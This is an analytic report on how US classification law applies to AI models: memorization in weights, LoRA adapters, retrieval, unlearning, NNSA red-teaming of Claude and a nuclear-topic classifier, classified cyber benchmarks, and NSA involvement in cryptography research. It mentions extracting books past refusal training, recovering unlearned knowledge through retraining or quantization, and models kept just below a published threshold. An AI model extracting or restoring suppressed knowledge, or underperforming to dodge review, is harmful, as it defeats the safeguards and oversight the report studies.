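The table compares two collections. The small one is 5,000 two-page reports, or 30 million bits. The large one is the size of the Pentagon's backlog of paper documents, which is 140 million pages according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), or 420 billion bits. It gives an idea of how much a very ambitious program might digitize. The adapter in the first row is a small file of extra weights, and 200 million parameters is a typical adapter size for a model with 70 billion parameters.

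| What holds the data | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Compared with 5,000 reports | Compared with 140 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 200 million parameters | 0.72 billion bits | 24 times as large | 0.17 percent |
| Full model, 70 billion parameters | 252 billion bits | 8,400 times as large | 60 percent |

This is a long extrapolation because Morris and colleagues trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch, and did not measure adapters. A commercial model has also used much of its capacity on its original training data. A lower rate would not change the result for the small collection, though. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and at that rate the adapter could still hold the 5,000 reports 13 times over.

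The figures set an upper limit on what the weights could hold, and a short training run may store far less. By these figures, even a small file could hold several thousand reports. A small, carefully chosen set of Secret reports is also riskier per document than an enormous archive, because the model has space to memorize the whole set.

### When the model is a compilation

Even if no report is recoverable, an official might classify the weights as a compilation of unclassified facts that together reveal a secret. According to an essay from Canisius University, language models make this risk harder to manage. The Defense Department has long had systems that infer new facts from old ones, but people wrote the rules for those systems, and the rules were few enough that someone could check that none would produce classified content. A language model combines whatever its training data allow.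 The essay's example is a data set with reports of troop movements, sensor readings from the same area and dates, and technical documents. Each might be harmless alone, but a user could ask a question whose answer requires all of them.

The compilation rule clearly applies to an answer that sets out the connection. It is harder to say whether it also applies to the weights, because a model may be able to work out the connection without containing it. A geography student with an atlas and a railway timetable can work out where an army would gather, but that does not make the atlas classified. If the training data lead the model to state the connection readily in response to simple questions, the weights do seem to reveal it. If the user has to supply half the facts and guide the reasoning, it is more natural to say that the user produced the compilation.

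The rule matters most for the first stage of the March plan, even though that stage looks like the safe one. Anybody can buy commercial satellite images, which are unclassified. But suppose the Pentagon labels 20,000 of them to show the model what to find, and most of the labels mark one type of mobile radar in one province. The model would be unusually good at finding that radar, and anyone who tested it on many kinds of equipment would notice. An official could classify the labeled set and the resulting weights because they reveal what the Pentagon is looking for. If the existing guide does not cover the connection, the company's engineers should ask the agency before they move the trained model to an ordinary server.

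The same danger arises when agencies release information piece by piece. In a pilot the Pentagon is starting, an Air Force system called ACME will use AI to help manage classification decisions. DefenseScoop raises the concern that faster declassification would let adversaries assemble secrets from the released parts. A company that collects declassified documents as training data for the Pentagon would do some of that assembly itself.

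### The level, the date and the people who may use the model

Once the weights count as derivatively classified, the ordinary rules apply to them as a whole, because nobody can mark parts of them separately. Training on one Top Secret report and 5,000 Secret ones would therefore make the entire file Top Secret.

Declassification dates work in a similar way. If one report identifies a human source and has a date far beyond 25 years, the weights get that date too, and they stay classified long after the model has become useless. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a list of the source documents, and a list of 5,000 reports may itself be sensitive because the titles show what the agency collects.

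Mistakes in the classification of source documents also carry over to the model. An Air Force request for information in August 2026 described the existing process as prone to high error rates and frequent overclassification, DefenseScoop reports. Overmarking a document restricts access to that document, but if a model is trained on it, the whole model might become unavailable to most of its intended users.

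The trained models could also reveal secrets to the wrong users inside the Pentagon. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was concerned that one model serving the whole department could give people information they had no clearance to see, according to Engadget's summary. He did not expect the secrets to reach the public, since the models would be for military use only. Fortune (2026) compares the problem to a company that trains a chatbot on all its important files, such as a law firm's case documents. A lawyer on one case could then receive facts from another that the firm had promised to keep separate.

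Clearance alone does not solve this, because access to classified information also requires a need to know. A model trained on reports about two operations contains information about both, but an officer assigned to one should not be able to question it about the other. According to Biometric Update, an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI in national security recognized the problem in general terms, listing "classification and compartmentalization" among the challenges that new guidance had to address. Training the model to refuse such questions would be a poor substitute for restricting access, because researchers easily got past refusal training to extract books from models.

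### Putting the secrets in an adapter

A developer can confine the effect of classified training by leaving the original weights alone. Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues (2021) introduced the most common method in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a grid *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two narrow grids, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The model then calculates with

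*W* + *BA*

instead of *W*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the two together contain about 262,000, or less than 0.4 percent as many. The pair of small grids, repeated for each layer of the model, is the adapter. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the method cut the file that engineers had to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

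This design fits the security manual's preference for putting classified material in an addendum rather than classifying the whole document. The adapter serves as the addendum and is classified Secret, while the base model's weights stay unclassified and identical to the commercial copy. The agency could keep one adapter for each compartment and load only the one a user has permission to use.

The comparison is imperfect because the rule is about documents and was probably written for reports with a few Secret paragraphs. It therefore works better as an argument to an agency than as a duty the agency must follow. An adapter also does nothing without its base model, whereas a reader can understand an addendum without the main text. This dependence does little to protect the classified material when anyone can download the base, as with Nemotron. A closed base such as GPT-6 would give more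 protection, but the secrecy of Pentagon reports would then depend partly on how well OpenAI guards its commercial product.

The separation is also easily lost, because engineers often add *BA* to *W* and save the result as a single file, which runs slightly faster. The combined file is as classified as the adapter, and someone who also has the original weights could subtract them from it to recover the adapter's changes. A contract should therefore require that the adapter and the original weights be stored separately, including in every backup.

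Adapters take up less space and probably also memorize less. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using a measure that also counts output closely resembling the training text. They found that models trained with LoRA memorized significantly less and still did their tasks well. But the capacity estimate is a reason to keep the Secret marking, because an adapter can memorize less than a fully fine-tuned model and still memorize a good deal when the training set is small.

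The Pentagon's wish to use many suppliers creates one practical drawback. Vincent writes that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told reporters in September that the leading developer changes every month and "maybe every week". An adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained with, so each change of supplier or version would require another training run on the classified data, with another set of backups and another Secret file to track.

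### Filtering, noise and retrieval

Filtering the training data reduces what the model can learn. An agency could remove duplicate passages, leave out the few reports with the highest classification level or the latest declassification date, and replace real names and places with invented ones. Even if the weights remain classified, each step may lower their classification from Top Secret to Secret or allow them to be declassified decades sooner.

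There is good evidence that a model has difficulty reproducing information missing from its training data. For the study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, though they could still use such information when a user put it in the prompt. However, filtering depends on someone recognizing what to remove. The Pentagon's obvious guide is its classification markings, so a filter that relied on them would miss a report marked too low. Filtering also defeats the purpose if the agency wants the model to learn the secrets.

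Engineers can also add a measured amount of random noise during training. This method, called differential privacy, mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single passage can influence the result. In 2025 Google used it to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. Google tested the model much as Cooper and colleagues had tested theirs, by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50, and found no detectable memorization. But the noise made the model less capable, roughly on par with ordinary models from five years earlier.

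This would be the best available evidence for a developer who wants weights declared unclassified, since it rests on more than a failed attack. But VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, so a secret that appears in 300 reports, such as the location of a listening post, could still influence the model through all of them.

Retrieval avoids the problem with weights. The agency stores its reports in a searchable index, and when a user asks a question, the system finds the relevant passages and places them in the prompt. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* compares retrieval to a secure room from which the model gets data only when it needs them. The article also cites Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, who says analysts can retrieve only what their job allows. This restriction addresses Mehta's concern far better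 than a shared set of trained weights could. The system can also show which reports it used, so an analyst can cite them when marking the answer. When an agency withdraws a report, staff delete it from the index.

Retrieval does not make the answers or the index any less secret, and it teaches skills poorly. A model that has never learned to read radar images will not learn much from ten of them in a prompt, and an analyst looking for a pattern spread across 50,000 reports cannot fit them all in a prompt. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes a catch-22, in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less useful. For most work with text, though, an agency should try retrieval first and train on classified material only when retrieval has clearly failed. A sensible approach would be to teach the model the form of the work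 with fictional or unclassified reports and supply the secrets at run time.

### Whether unlearning could support declassification

Suppose an agency has trained a model on Secret reports and later wants to share it with an ally or an uncleared contractor. Declassifying the reports would remove the reason for classifying the weights, though the agency would have to confirm this, and some reports will stay secret for decades. The alternative is to remove the reports' contents from the model, which researchers call unlearning. Most methods train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers.

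Getting a model to stop revealing facts is much easier than removing them from its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used several unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from a model. They then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others, which could not be deduced from the first group. The model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy, which showed that the hidden facts were still in its weights.

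In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) restored knowledge that models had supposedly forgotten, without training them further. They reduced the precision of the weights to 4 bits per number, as engineers routinely do to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, this raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained from an average of 21 percent to 83 percent.

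An official who declassified a model on the basis of unlearning would take a risk that redacting a paper document does not involve. A reviewer can see that the name is gone from a redacted page, but can only observe that an unlearned model has not produced it yet. The recipient would then have years to try methods that did not exist at the time of the review. Officials should not rely on unlearning to declassify a model until researchers can show removal as convincingly as a redacted page does.

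Retraining can remove classified reports from a model. If the agency trained an adapter on the reports, it can delete the adapter and share the base model, which needs no declassification because it was never classified. To remove only some of the reports, it can train a new adapter from the original base without them. This takes far less computing than training the base did, but it works only if the agency kept the unmodified base, the training set and a record of which reports went into each adapter. The agency would still have to review the new adapter's remaining training data, and the old adapter and its backups would stay Secret.

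## Nuclear and cyber tests whose results are classified

Testing a model with Secret questions gives the testers new information about it, which the government can classify. A model sold to the public may therefore have a test score that most of its developer's staff are not allowed to see. The testing does not change the model's weights, as training on Secret reports would.

The executive order requires the government to have an interest in the information it classifies. It has that interest in a test result it produces, but not in weights that the company made for itself. Similarly, if an army laboratory measures how well a drone from a camera shop sees through a new kind of camouflage, the measurement may be Secret while the drone stays on sale.

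### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its staff can judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, which few people at an AI company could do. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the agency to learn whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. For a year, NNSA staff "red teamed" the models in a secure environment, posing as attackers trying to extract dangerous answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partnership also looked for safe ways to deploy Claude in top secret environments.

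The NNSA then used the red team's findings to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It deliberately wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive, and the team used it to build a filter for a public service. The company does not name the level, but the list was probably unclassified, given that use.

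Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. To test it, the company generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Using artificial prompts protected users' privacy and the NNSA's secrets. The agency checked the classifier's labels against the correct ones, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

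In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless prompts, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2 percent of dangerous prompts it missed, which made up 3.8 percent of the whole set. Dangerous prompts were therefore about 73 percent of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones if the total was near 300. With no false alarms in about 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

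Nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce 1,000 wrong flags among 100,000 of them. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

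All these numbers are about the filter. Anthropic published no figures for how often Claude gave the NNSA's testers a dangerous answer or how good those answers were, the results an outside researcher would most want to see.

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for similar work with the NNSA. It later listed the classifier among its past projects when it announced a wider partnership with the Department of Energy. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 for national security testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

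### Restricted Data and privately generated information

Nuclear information has its own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) cites the act as the basis for the department's authority. The act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

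Unlike the ordinary rules, the nuclear rules in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allow the Department of Energy to classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary may make this decision, which must be in writing, and neither can delegate it. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice need not reveal any details. This rule is now section 1045.90 of title 10. Older writing cites it as section 1045.21, its number in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) before the department rewrote the rules in December 2018.

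The rest of the rules narrow the power considerably. The department presumes that basic science, including mathematics, physics and engineering, is unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data. It must consider whether informed observers already know the information, whether the information would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The department's classification director must not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. But a document containing Restricted Data is never automatically declassified on a set date, unlike most other classified documents.

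It is unclear how these rules apply to new information that a model works out. Suppose a user asks a commercial model to combine a hundred published physics papers, and it produces a correct, previously unpublished description of a weapon component. New information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's classification director decides. But section 1045.90 allows private information to be classified "only" through a written decision by one of the two top officials. The better reading is that section 1045.90 governs because it is more specific, so the description is not Restricted Data until one of them signs such a decision. A company would still be unwise to publish the description without asking the department, because the act's definition covers "all data" on the subject and makes no exception for private work.

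The nuclear rules also come closer than the executive order to covering the weights of a commercial model. They define classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals" classified information. If someone leaked a classified design detail and a developer's web crawler collected it, a model that can repeat the detail arguably fits that definition, because a leak does not declassify information. Taken literally, the definition would also cover every copy of the model and any search engine's index that held the same page. The department could hardly enforce that, and trying to would show the public where to find the detail. Filtering the model's answers would be much more practical.

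People with access to Restricted Data must also follow a "no comment" rule. Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data*, when such information appears in the open literature, they may not confirm its accuracy or classification, because a comment can do further damage by showing that it is real. This makes it hard to give feedback on a model that learned from public text. If Claude repeats a detail from an obscure website and an NNSA tester tells Anthropic's uncleared staff that this was the dangerous answer, the tester has in effect confirmed the detail. A general list of indicators avoids this problem because it describes a kind of conversation without assessing any single claim.

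### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The nuclear tests began as a voluntary arrangement with one company, while the second program covers the whole industry and concerns hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

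The order separately called for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners" (organizations chosen for early access). A draft from May had allowed 90 days. President Trump canceled the signing of that draft after technology executives lobbied against it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Both versions ruled out a mandatory license for new models.

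Joining the framework is voluntary, but the NSA can benchmark any model it can obtain, including one whose weights are public, without the developer's agreement. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes a post making this point by Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

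The order shifted government testing from the Commerce Department toward the intelligence agencies. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the two had been at odds over who should evaluate models. By then Commerce's CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations under agreements that included renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). He asked them to let it publish as far as possible, citing its public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company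 DeepSeek.

Those reports show that a government laboratory can test a model's weaknesses and publish useful results. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same for an unreleased American model, because the DeepSeek models were already public and warning people away from them served American policy.

### What the government has set up and what developers learn

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmarking process and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*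 (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

Some of its contents have leaked. In the version officials showed companies on August 4, a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which is clearly defined (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions. This lets testers examine something close to the final product, but leaves the developer little time to fix any problems the testers find.

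Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained of being left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the companies left without a copy of the document, which officials did not let them scan or photograph, so they have had to work largely from memory. One person familiar with the process described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Axios' sources also said that nobody had settled how a company should approach the government or who would review its model.

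It is odd to set companies' obligations in an unclassified document that they may read but not copy. Compliance officers from two companies who attended the meeting may remember the definition differently, and neither has a copy to check. Although the document is unclassified, they can learn the threshold only if the government chooses to tell them.

Under the order, the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its model's full results, only that the model is covered, or nothing. If the results are Secret, even the developer's chief executive may lack the clearance to see them. The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court and provides no appeal against a designation. A cleared company that receives a result could challenge the result's classification through the ordinary procedure, but that would not change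 the score or remove the model's designation.

The order also makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements". These seem mainly meant to protect developers, because the order lists them alongside intellectual property and insider risk as limits on how the government may use their models. But an agreement under the framework could bind both sides, and the terms are not public.

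A company may be worse off if it stays out. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a summer in which the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days through an export control order, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. De Mooy thinks labs probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the situation in some ways to "a secret regulatory regime", but it is mainly about the separate dispute over encryption.

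In September, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These audits and evaluations could produce a second set of results outside the classification rules. A company's auditor could find the same hacking ability in a model that the NSA had found and describe it freely, provided the auditor had not been given the classified result and the work was not commissioned for the government.

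### Who holds the questions, the scores and the explanations

| | Nuclear tests of Claude | Cyber benchmark under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The NNSA, which gave Anthropic some example prompts | The NSA and the agencies it works with |
| Scores | The NNSA; Anthropic published the filter's scores | The NSA, which may share them "as appropriate" |
| Explanation of a failure | The NNSA, which turned part of it into indicators | The NSA, with no published method for passing it on |
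| Weights | Anthropic | The developer, with a temporary copy in government hands |

Developers benefit most from the explanation of a test result. Their engineers can't tell what to fix from a score of 71 percent on a secret test, but they could act on a sentence explaining that the model will attack industrial controllers if the user claims to be the plant's operator. The explanation is also the part most likely to reveal how the test works, so the government has the most reason to withhold it.

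Facts about the same test can also be classified differently. The fact that the NNSA tested Claude is public. An agency could release a tested model's name or the test date while keeping the model's score Secret. A developer that joins a testing program should ask for a separate row for each of these items in the classification guide.

### Reasons for keeping the tests secret

The case for keeping questions about nuclear weapons secret is very strong. A good question about weapon design has to be specific, so readers can learn from it which problems a designer must solve, and an answer key would do even more harm.

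Keeping the questions secret also makes cyber tests better. If the NSA published its benchmark, the questions would spread across the web and into the training data of later models, which could then score well from memorized answers. Some tests may also use software flaws that nobody has patched, or techniques the NSA uses against foreign networks.

The NSA also has an operational interest in what it finds. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government advance knowledge of what is coming. Such knowledge of offensive abilities and defenses could be strategically valuable, and so worth keeping private. By this reasoning, even a score published without details should be protected, because a foreign intelligence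 service could use it to identify which American model was most worth stealing.

That interest can conflict with the interests of everyone who uses the software. An agency that hacks foreign networks may want a model's best technique to stay unknown, while a hospital would want to defend against it. Doc McConnell, a former official at the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, told Federal News Network that classified benchmarking and nondisclosure would delay network defenders' access to new models (*AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*). The order partly addresses this concern by creating a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. If a model discovers a flaw in a common router during a secret test, the clearinghouse could help get the router fixed without revealing which model found the flaw or how, so the router's users would benefit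 but the model's developer would learn nothing.

These reasons do little to justify a secret threshold. De Mooy points out that export control rules have long published the encryption key lengths and computing speeds that trigger them, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. She proposes doing the same for AI by naming the abilities that lead to a review, so that a developer can predict the outcome before it finishes training. A company could respond by training a model to stop just short of a published threshold. That is a real risk if the threshold is a simple number such as the amount of computing used in training, which De Mooy treats only as a first screen. The risk is smaller with a description such as "can break into a defended company network without help", because a model kept below that threshold would also be less dangerous.

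The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. They could catch a badly designed test without anyone publishing it. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency. Developers would also remain as poorly informed as before unless the assessors were allowed to talk to them.

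### Fixing and disclosing a weakness

Companies usually fix a model that fails a test by training it on examples like the ones it failed. If the test questions are Secret, training on them could make the weights derivatively classified, and the company could then no longer sell the model. Any fix for a commercial product therefore has to come from unclassified material.

The NNSA's indicators show how an agency can supply that material. But Anthropic's staff could not write an artificial prompt about a secret they did not know. If the indicators left out a dangerous topic, the 300 prompts probably did too, and the classifier could score well while missing that topic entirely. The agency could close much of this gap by running its original classified questions against the filtered model and telling the company only whether the filter had caught enough of them. This would reveal very little,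 and the company would at least know to keep working if the filter had not caught enough.

If the agency gives only a vague warning, the company can block a wider area than necessary. Anthropic notes that an overly cautious model may refuse to help with legitimate coursework in nuclear engineering. New refusals can also hint at what worried the government. Someone could ask two versions of a model the same 10,000 questions and find the few topics that only the newer one refuses to discuss. Broad restrictions hide the sensitive topic better than narrow ones, but they annoy more customers.

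For cyber weaknesses, a developer's best option is often to find the problem through its own testing. AI companies employ people skilled at testing hacking ability, and they can publish what they find using their own money and questions. OpenAI released its Astra model with the company's highest cybersecurity risk rating, which no agency had to approve. A company's own testing works much less well for nuclear weapons, because the company lacks the expertise and its findings could become Restricted Data. This option also gets harder once cleared employees have seen the classified result, because the company may then have to prove that it found the weakness independently.

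The company should base what it tells customers on those independent findings. It can describe its own tests and safeguards in as much detail as it likes. It should be more careful with statements such as "government testing found no serious problems", which disclose a result even without giving a number. If the company said this about three models but not the fourth, readers would correctly conclude that testing of the fourth had found serious problems. De Mooy suggests that the government publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Companies could then refer to a standard public outcome instead of inventing their own wording.

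Some weaknesses are too serious to leave in a released model while engineers search for an unclassified fix. Cleared engineers may not be allowed to explain them to uncleared managers, so a company that takes part in these tests needs at least one cleared executive who can delay a release without giving a reason. The executive's colleagues need to have agreed in advance to accept such a delay.

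## Cryptography research at IBM in the 1970s and at AI labs in 2026

The government can classify the scores from its nuclear and cyber tests because it runs the tests. It has a weaker claim when a company's own researchers discover something dangerous. Around 1974, an IBM team designing a cipher for public use found a powerful new way to break ciphers. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who were testing unreleased models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA intervened both times, but no public record shows that a contract made either discovery secret.

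### The attack IBM found

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked industry for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted a modified version of its earlier cipher Lucifer, and the government adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the block and passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. Ordinary algebra could undo the rest of the cipher, so its strength depends mainly on these tables.

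The attack IBM found is now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages, *X* and *X′*, that always differ in the same chosen bits. DES mixes in the key *K* with an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The key therefore drops out of the difference:

(*X* ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*X′* ⊕ *K*) = *X* ⊕ *X′*

An S-box turns a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. The attacker can follow the most likely differences from round to round to predict the difference just before the last round, then check which key bits fit the prediction. Over enough pairs, the correct bits fit more often than the wrong ones.

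IBM's designers chose the S-boxes to resist this attack. Under one of their rules, no more than eight of the 32 pairs of inputs to an S-box with a given difference could produce the same output difference. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, published the rules in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He showed that, with these safeguards, the attack needs more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of text chosen by the attacker. At one megabyte per second, the target would take over 30 years to encrypt that much.

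Two cryptographers in Israel, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered the attack independently and published it in 1990. According to a note in their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Coppersmith revealed shortly before the book went to the publisher that IBM's team had known of the attack in 1974, about 16 years before it became public.

### What IBM agreed with the NSA

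According to Coppersmith, IBM stayed silent after discussions with the NSA. Explaining the design would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. IBM could publish the cipher, including its S-boxes, but not its reasons for choosing them.

This made some outsiders fear that the NSA had planted a weakness in the S-boxes, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated. Its full study was classified, but *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) summarized it for the public. The committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had indirectly assisted with the S-boxes, and had certified that it knew of no statistical or mathematical weakness in the cipher. It also found that the agency had not tampered with the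 design and that IBM had made the decisions.

The summary could not settle whether the S-boxes were sound, because the best evidence was their resistance to an attack that was still secret. The length of the key was a more reasonable worry. The NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64, and they settled on 56, which left 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have.

### The legal footing of IBM's silence

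According to Coppersmith, IBM decided to stay silent after talks with the government, not because the government ordered it to. From his account alone, IBM's silence would look like a voluntary arrangement with a government agency.

Other accounts show a closer relationship between IBM and the NSA. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency gave a security clearance to Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's work on the cipher, and brought him in to work on it with the agency. In his book *Crypto* (2001), the journalist Steven Levy quotes Tuchman as saying that the NSA asked the team to stamp its documents confidential. The team numbered them and locked them in safes because, Tuchman said, "they were considered U.S. government classified".

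It is hard to tell what made the papers classified. The executive order then in force, signed by Richard Nixon in 1972, applied to "official" information. An attack that IBM's employees worked out on IBM's time would not obviously qualify. Notes of a meeting at which the NSA commented on the S-boxes probably would, since they would contain the agency's own information. Tuchman did not distinguish between the two in his remark, and a team told to lock up everything would have little reason to separate them.

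Section 117.13(f), the present rule for cleared contractors, did not exist then, but it would distinguish more clearly between IBM's discovery of the attack and a later design memo. If IBM found the attack before the NSA told it anything classified, the discovery would not meet the rule's test, because it incorporated nothing the government had supplied. A memo that combined the attack with the agency's advice could meet it. The answer therefore depends on whether the discovery came before IBM's first classified conversation with the NSA, and the public accounts do not give the date of that conversation.

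IBM had good reason to cooperate whatever the law required, because it wanted the government to adopt its cipher and the NSA's opinion strongly influenced that decision.

### The NSA's request in 2026

AI companies had already published attacks on ciphers before the NSA's request became public. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds than the standard. Neither finding affected systems in use.

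Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, VandeHei reports. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request came weeks before rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. As of December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

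Reuters went further on December 6, as Faisal (2026) summarizes in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. Its sources said that Anthropic had put such work on hold since October, that Google had almost stopped it in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on December 5 that mentions neither a request nor a pause. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly reported them to the government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The findings do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their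 methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

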